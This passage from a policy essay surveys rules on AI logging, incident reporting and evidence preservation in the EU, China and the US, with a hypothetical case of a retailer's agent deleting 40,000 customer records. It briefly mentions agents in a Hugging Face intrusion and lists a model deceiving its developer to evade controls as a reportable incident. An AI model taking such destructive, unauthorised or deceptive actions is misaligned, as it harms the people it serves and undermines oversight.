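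The Commission's guidance on these reports was due by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September, when it also released a reporting template. The draft (European Commission, 2025) follows the OECD's framework for AI incidents where possible, which would make it easier to compare cases across countries. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

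### Which duties apply now

Under the original timetable, the logging rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The amending regulation postponed both dates because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were not ready on time.

| Duty | Articles | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging, retention of logs and documents, authorities' access to providers' logs | 12, 18, 19, 21, 26 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
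| Reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Office orders to retain data | 75a | 2 August 2026 |
| Incident tracking and reports for the most capable general-purpose models | 55 | 2 August 2025 |

Whether providers must already report serious incidents is less certain than the table suggests. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay affects only Chapter III of the Act, and the reporting duty, Article 73, is in Chapter IX. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, if a hiring tool harms somebody in December 2026, its provider may have no enforceable duty to report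 the harm, though a court could read the provisions differently.

Under the exemption, a provider that puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the logging rules, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for agents, because developers change models and scaffolds every few months, but companies may dispute whether a new model is a significant design change.

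By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already provides equal protection, and it may limit duties in those areas, including those in Articles 12, 18 and 19. Machinery is now under its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to it by August 2028.

### The most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that lawmakers did not postpone these rules. The strictest ones apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does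 not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must describe the chain of events and analyse the cause, including the inputs and outputs involved, and keep these records for at least five years.

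The code sets no minimum retention period for ordinary conversations. A developer that signs the code but deletes its logs after 30 days could have very little to report if it learns of a death 45 days after the relevant conversation.

It is also unclear whether the rules would cover an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The duties apply to models on the European market, and the Commission treats all versions a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. The duty to report would therefore cover OpenAI's research model if it came from the same run as a model on sale in Europe, but might not if OpenAI trained it separately.

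### A standard for what to log

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, points out that the Act does not specify what data to record. A provider has to decide this based on its own risk assessment and the system's purpose. That is reasonable for a product with well-known dangers. It is less reasonable for an agent, because the provider will log events related to the failures it foresaw, and investigators often have to explain other failures.

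The final draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The standard may make logs more uniform, but companies are meant to use it with a risk management system, so they will probably still choose which events to record based on the same risk assessment.

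A separate European standard, EN 18229-1, is the one intended to give companies that follow it a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. VDE, a German engineering association, reports that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, for example in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users. The draft also covers how to choose which events to log and what to tell deployers about logging.

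*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international standard to 2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the European version's planned publication date. If it appears on time, companies will have less than six months to apply it before the first logging duties begin.

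### The deleted customers under the Act

The Act doesn't require the retailer to log what its agent does, because the system isn't high-risk. Annex III does not include tidying a shop's customer database, and the agent is not part of a regulated product. The European Commission confirms that agents have no category of their own and that only the uses listed in Annex III count. It also repeats an estimate, made when it was preparing the Act, that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

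The Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose and gives little weight to what they are permitted to do. It requires a log from a program that only ranks job applicants but not from an agent that can delete 40,000 live records. One could defend this on the grounds that the high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, while losing a customer list is mainly a commercial matter. Requiring logs from every office agent would also create large new stores of personal data. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but before it adds a use, people may suffer harm that nobody can investigate.

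Suppose the retailer also used its agent to rank applicants for seasonal jobs, and the agent deleted 400 applications. Once the postponed rules apply, that system would be high-risk. The retailer built the scaffold for its own use, so it would probably be both provider and deployer. It would have to keep the logs for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. It would also need a written agreement with the model's developer covering the information and technical access required to comply. The retailer could use this agreement to find out which exact model version produced each response and to get advance notice of any change.

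Whether the log explained the deletion would depend on how the retailer interpreted Article 12. The retailer might argue that it need only log the start and end of the run, the delete command and the number of deleted rows, although the database server already records most of that. On a stricter reading, the log would also need to include the delegation to the second agent and the permission check, since both help to identify a risk. The January memory note and the mark showing that the scaffold had shortened the table description best explain the agent's mistake. The log would be most likely to omit these two records, because few risk assessments would list a shortened description as a hazard.

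*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The retailer's log, for example, would show that the employee wrote "tidy up", but not whether anybody had decided that this allowed deletion. The paper proposes a minimum record of exchanges between people and AI. Its interpretation of Article 12 is stricter than the wording requires, and no authority has yet had to enforce the article.

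The retailer might also have to report the incident. The deletion could count as serious harm to property or, since the applications contained personal data, as a breach of law that protects fundamental rights. It would probably count as neither if the retailer restored everything from a backup within a few hours.

### China's rules and Europe's trading rules

China's six-month minimum is much older and covers far more companies. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. "Network operators" includes most companies with a computer network, so the retailer would need such logs there whatever its agent did. Under China's labelling rules of September 2025, a service that supplies AI-generated content without a visible label at a user's request must also log who received it and keep that log for six months.

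These rules are more useful for tracing people and attacks than for explaining what a model did. Neither requires a company to keep an agent's context or reasoning. China's 2023 measures on generative AI even forbid services from keeping inputs that could identify a user, unless the service has a legal basis for doing so.

Europe's rules for high-frequency trading, in which software places orders within fractions of a second, apply to few firms but are very precise. Since January 2018 these firms have had to record every order, including cancelled ones, in a fixed format and keep the records for five years. Each record identifies the person or algorithm behind the investment decision, and the firm's clocks must stay within 100 microseconds of standard time. Firms that use trading algorithms must also record each material change to the software, including who made it, who approved it and when.

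| | EU AI Act | China's Cybersecurity Law | EU high-frequency trading rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep records | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Network operators | High-frequency trading firms |
| What the rules specify | Fields for remote biometric identification; purposes for everything else | Network operations and security events | Fixed fields for every order |
| Minimum period | Six months | Six months | Five years |

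A rule for agents could copy the change log and the limit on clock errors from the rules for trading orders, but not the fixed fields, because an agent's context is too varied for them. The five-year retention period would be harder to justify because an agent's context reveals much more about people's private lives than trading orders do. The AI Act leaves some of these choices to financial law by having banks that use high-risk systems keep their logs with the records that financial rules already require.

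### How much the duties would secure

Six months is only the minimum. If rejected job applicants have a year to sue, a hiring system's logs should arguably be kept for at least a year. But each company decides what period is appropriate, and the GDPR's limit on how long personal data can be stored gives it a legitimate reason to choose the minimum. If people are slow to notice harm, the logs they need as evidence may already have been deleted.

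A company that complies with the AI Act must still follow data protection law. If an agent's context includes an applicant's address, for example, the company must decide whether the address is relevant to a risk, and a wrong decision could break one of the two laws. A provider can reduce this danger by encrypting each person's details with a separate key, but it still has to decide which details to log. Article 12 of the AI Act also does not require tamper-evident logs, so a company could meet its logging duty with a file that its own staff can edit.

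These duties have not begun, so the evidence about compliance is indirect. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that small deployers often lack proof that they monitor their systems and keep logs. It describes teams that rely on an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. The article reports a practitioner's impression and gives no count of companies.

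Yu and colleagues tested agent frameworks and found that some saved too little to rebuild the conversation history. A deployer using one of these could keep every log the system produced for six months, as Article 26 requires, and still be unable to show what the agent had read before it acted. Early flight recorder rules had a similar weakness. Airlines carried the required recorders, but many were partly broken.

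## Duties to preserve and disclose records after harm

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to log what their AI systems do. But any company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and a judge can penalise it if they disappear.

### When the duty begins

US judges developed the duty to preserve evidence case by case. It begins when a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. A general possibility of being sued is not enough. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case, a federal judge in New York found that the bank's duty began about four months before the employee made a formal complaint, because people at the bank already expected her to sue.

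The duty covers relevant material that the company holds or has a right to obtain. In *Zubulake*, the bank had to suspend routine deletion and issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to keep anything that might be relevant. The judge did not expect the bank to keep every email.

Suppose the retailer is American. When the clerk notices a missing account on Friday morning, the retailer may have no reason to expect a claim. On day 12 a landscaping firm writes that it lost a contract because its orders vanished with its account, and demands compensation. From then on the retailer must keep the agent's log, the employee's messages and that night's backup, and stop the scaffold from overwriting the agent's memory. The developer still doesn't know about the dispute. If it has a thirty-day retention period and the retailer writes to it on day 20, ten days remain before it deletes its copy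 of the session. If the retailer waits until day 31, the developer will already have deleted the copy without breaking any duty.

It is less clear whether a developer that expects a claim must keep the old model in working order as well as the logs. Without the model, investigators cannot test an explanation of the incident by repeated sampling.

### Sanctions for lost electronic records

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since December 2015, governs lost electronic records in federal courts. A judge works through these points:

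1. Did the company have a duty to keep the record when it lost it?
2. Did it lose the record because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the record or replace it from another source?
4. If all three answers are yes and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.
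5. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company outright.

Carelessness never justifies the penalties in point 5, even if it is gross.

| What happened to the retailer's log | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Routine deletion on day 10, before anyone complained | No sanction, because the duty had not begun |
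| Routine deletion on day 40, because nobody switched it off | Measures to cure the harm |
| A manager deleted it on day 40 to hide the missing approval rule | An instruction to the jury, or judgment against the retailer |
| The retailer lost its copy, but its hosting firm has another | No sanction, because the record is replaceable |
| The scaffold never saved the reasoning text | No sanction, because no record existed to lose |

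The last row matters most for AI systems, because Rule 37(e) does not penalise a company for choosing never to create a record. The committee that drafted the rule also noted that breaking another retention law does not by itself prove that a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence for the lawsuit.

Once a duty to preserve records has begun, automatic deletion does not excuse their loss. Google deleted employees' internal chats after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on, and it still left that choice to employees after litigation had started. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve the chats, and later allowed the jury in Epic Games' antitrust case to infer that the lost chats would have been unfavorable to Google.

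California's civil procedure code generally protects a party that loses electronic records through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. In 2023 a California appeals court ruled that this protection ends once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely. Federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun.

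### Chat records after a death

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint quoted at length from the ChatGPT conversations on his phone. OpenAI replied that November that the excerpts needed more context. It filed fuller transcripts under seal and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides can use the conversations to argue about what the words meant and what OpenAI should have done, but the transcripts do not show what happened inside the company. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and only OpenAI's records could show whether any safeguard or person responded.

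Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. When the estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, it had only the conversations Soelberg had posted online, and it said OpenAI had refused to supply the full history. Any chats he deleted that summer were more likely than usual to survive, because the preservation order in the New York Times case was then in force.

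A preservation duty would stop OpenAI from erasing Soelberg's conversations, but it would not let his victim's estate read them before suing. In California, a person can ask a court to preserve evidence before filing a lawsuit, but cannot use that procedure to find out whether they have a claim. Families have to draft a complaint from the fragments they have and ask for the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence after a lawsuit begins. OpenAI has a reasonable privacy argument for refusing strangers who ask for a dead user's chats. That argument is weaker against the estate of someone the user killed, and a judge could limit disclosure to the conversations about the victim.

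### The crash file in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed video and sensor data into a single file, uploaded it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs' lawyers that it did not have the file. Years after the crash, a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, including evidence that Tesla's servers had received the upload. Tesla then found its copy. The company described its handling of the data as clumsy but denied hiding anything. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible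 for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Nobody can tell how much the dispute over the file affected the award.

Rule 37(e) would not have helped the plaintiffs much, because it covers files that are lost for good, and Tesla still had this one but had not produced it. Judges have other sanctions for withholding a record, but the other side first has to show that the record exists. The Florida plaintiffs could do so because they had access to the wrecked car's Autopilot computer. The retailer's customers have no similar access, because every record of the agent's run is on a computer belonging to the retailer, its hosting firm or the developer. With a receipt held by an outside party, they could also show that a record exists.

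### Incident reports in three states

Lawsuits depend on an injured person knowing whom to sue. Laws that require developers to report incidents can reveal harm earlier. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
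|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

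California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's act covers only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Few incidents qualify. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the Illinois bill, lists four kinds:

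- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

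California's list is almost the same. Neither list would normally cover a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, the false tip to Philadelphia police or the retailer's 40,000 customers. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no reported injury, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI seriously enough. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which cites doubts about whether the American state laws suit such events.

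LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that even when an incident qualifies, the three laws do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. In California, for example, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but it need not include a log. The statute's retention rule only requires a developer that redacts a document it must publish to keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer could therefore report an incident on day 15 and, if it did not yet expect a lawsuit or an investigation, delete the logs on day 30.

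New York came closer to filling this gap. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Later amendments replaced that text with provisions modelled on California's law. Even the original rule covered tests before release, not records of harm a model caused afterwards.

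Illinois will require an annual independent audit, and auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary. An audit might reveal poor record-keeping before an incident, but an auditor cannot examine a log that the developer has already deleted. The audit checks compliance with the act and the developer's own safety framework, so it covers logging mainly if the developer committed to it in the framework.

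Injured people cannot rely on the incident report either. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California exempts these reports from its public records laws to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From January 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis. The summaries may reveal trends, but they will not help a family identify the model that harmed someone.

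California has since passed two more laws, both signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that this would add a Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, but OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

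AB 1405 governs auditors' independence and conduct. An earlier version would have required the state to keep certain reports while an auditor remained enrolled and for ten years afterward. The official summary of the enacted law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions neither this requirement nor any duty for developers to keep logs.

California could narrow the gap without a new statute. Its Office of Emergency Services, which runs the incident reporting system, could ask every developer that reports an incident whether it has preserved the logs and the model. A developer could still answer "no", but it would do so knowingly. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, so other governments may copy what it does. But Congress may override part of state law. The FRONTIER Act,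 a federal bill described in the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, would do this and set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

### What federal prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors how to assess companies' controls on AI, which the government now calls "Super Intelligence". Prosecutors already consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. He told them to also ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the system did and of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved.

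Robinson reports some of the memo's sample questions. Could staff independent of the project reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies? Could the company preserve evidence once an investigation began? If it chose zero data retention, was that reasonable given the risks, and did it keep other evidence? The retailer could answer the last question well if its own scaffold saved every context, but a company with zero data retention and no log of its own would have trouble.

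Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo creates no new legal duty. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors may give credit for a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Detecting a problem early enough to repair and report it counts strongly in the company's favour. The memo covers companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026), so it applies to far more firms than the three state laws.

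The guidance's influence will depend on how much companies fear prosecution. A bank whose AI agents move money has good reason to prepare for prosecutors' questions about its records, but a chatbot company facing a negligence claim may not, because in most such cases no crime is suspected and prosecutors will never assess its records. The department can also revise the guidance at any time. Still, lawyers advising companies now have a federal document that treats deleting records as a choice a company may have to justify.

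### Europe's disclosure rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. A person who developed psychosis because of a chatbot might therefore have a claim, but a retailer could not claim for the loss of its customer database.

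Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible form, which is useful for long records such as a trajectory of two million tokens.

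Article 10 supplies the penalty. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after such an order.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

The directive's preamble gives the lack of a legally required logging function as an example of the second situation. Once they take effect, the AI Act's logging duties could therefore matter in private lawsuits. A court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

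This is much harsher than Rule 37(e) in one respect, because a claimant need not prove that the company meant to hide anything. But the company only has to disclose evidence "at its disposal". Claimants have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and usually up to ten years after the product reached the market. A company that routinely deletes its logs after thirty days may have nothing to disclose for most of that time. Deleting them is also risky for the company, because it will have nothing with which to rebut a presumption based on technical complexity.

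The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order companies to preserve or disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If a company ignored such an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

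### Designing a preservation duty

Legislators who want a specific duty for AI have two abandoned drafts to build on, and several existing rules from other fields.

| Rule | Trigger | What must be kept | For how long | By whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first version | None; the duty is routine | Safety tests and results | While the model is in use, plus five years | Developer | Civil penalties |
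| AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Court order at a claimant's request | Evidence about a suspected high-risk system | No fixed period | Provider or user of the system | Presumed breach of duty |
| US Stored Communications Act | Request from a government body | Existing records that the request covers | 90 days, plus 90 on a further request | Communications provider | None specified |
| British rule on children's deaths, 2025 | Notice from the regulator after a coroner's request | The child's use of an online service | One year, which a coroner can extend | Online service | Fines |
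| US aviation rule | Accident or reportable incident | Wreckage, recordings and related records | Until the NTSB takes custody or releases them | Airline | Civil penalties |

A court order is the slowest trigger for a duty to preserve records. Routine deletion may have removed the conversation by the time a family has found a lawyer and persuaded a judge. The aviation trigger is the fastest because it needs no request, but it works only when the company knows about the harm. An AI law could use the aviation trigger by requiring a company to preserve records as soon as it learned that its system might have caused serious harm. It could also require preservation when an injured person identified the account or incident in writing.

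The duty to preserve should cover records of the agent's run at every company involved. In the retailer's case, these are the log, the configuration, the agent's memory and the affected rows, plus the developer's copy of the session and the model version used. A notice to the retailer alone would save only some of these records, so the law should require the retailer to forward the notice to the developer within a day or two. The ninety-day period in the Stored Communications Act is long enough to find a lawyer but too short to complete an investigation. A year, with an extension while a claim or inquiry is open, would suit most cases.

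The company can keep the records if it immediately sends their hashes to an outside party. After a death, a public investigator should take a full copy.

The penalty has to outweigh what a company gains by deleting. A full log added $200,000 to the retailer's expected damages in the earlier example of a $2 million claim. Suppose customers can prove deliberate deletion in one case in ten, and the resulting presumption raises their chance of winning by 60 percentage points. That adds only

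0.1 × 0.6 × $2 million = $120,000,

so deletion still pays. If instead the company had to prove that it took reasonable care, and failed to do so half the time, the expected cost would be $600,000. The drawback is that some honest firms whose disks failed would lose cases they should have won. A legislator could reserve the harsher rule for agents with dangerous permissions and for companies large enough to keep good backups.

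### Cost, privacy and self-incrimination

Companies have made similar objections before. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights about the Justice Department's expectations for messaging apps complained that there was "no stopping point", because a firm that must keep chats could also be expected to record every video call and write up every conversation in the corridor. This is a fair objection to a duty to create records, but a preservation duty covers only records that already exist.

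Storage is cheap, and the main expense is handling the notices. If a developer receives 10,000 notices a month and its staff spend 15 minutes on each to check the sender and find the right account, that is 2,500 hours of work a month, or about 16 full-time jobs. A large developer can afford this and automate much of it. For a small deployer, one badly worded notice could require days of legal advice, so the law should specify exactly which records a notice covers.

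The same article also cites the GDPR's limits on keeping personal records, but these allow records to be kept for legal claims, and a hold on one account exposes few people. The greater danger is that holds never end. Lawyers have little reason to release a hold, because deleting records too soon may bring a sanction, while keeping too many rarely does. A fixed expiry date would help, with a duty to delete the records on that date unless somebody has renewed the hold.

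Companies have little basis for objecting that they should not have to preserve evidence against themselves. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1906 that a corporation has no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, and in 1988 that an employee who holds its records cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that they would incriminate the employee personally. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement but can demand documents that already exist. Under that distinction, a log that the scaffold wrote on the night of the deletion is an existing document.

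Federal evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the earlier product was defective. A developer worried that repairing a model will look like an admission can therefore fix it at once, provided that it keeps a copy of the version that failed.

Individuals have more protection than organizations against being forced to hand over records. If the only readable copy of a conversation is on a suspect's own laptop, handing it over may confirm that it exists and belongs to the suspect, and US courts sometimes treat that as forced testimony. Designs that leave the only readable log with the user may therefore let someone who used an agent to commit a crime withhold the best record of it.
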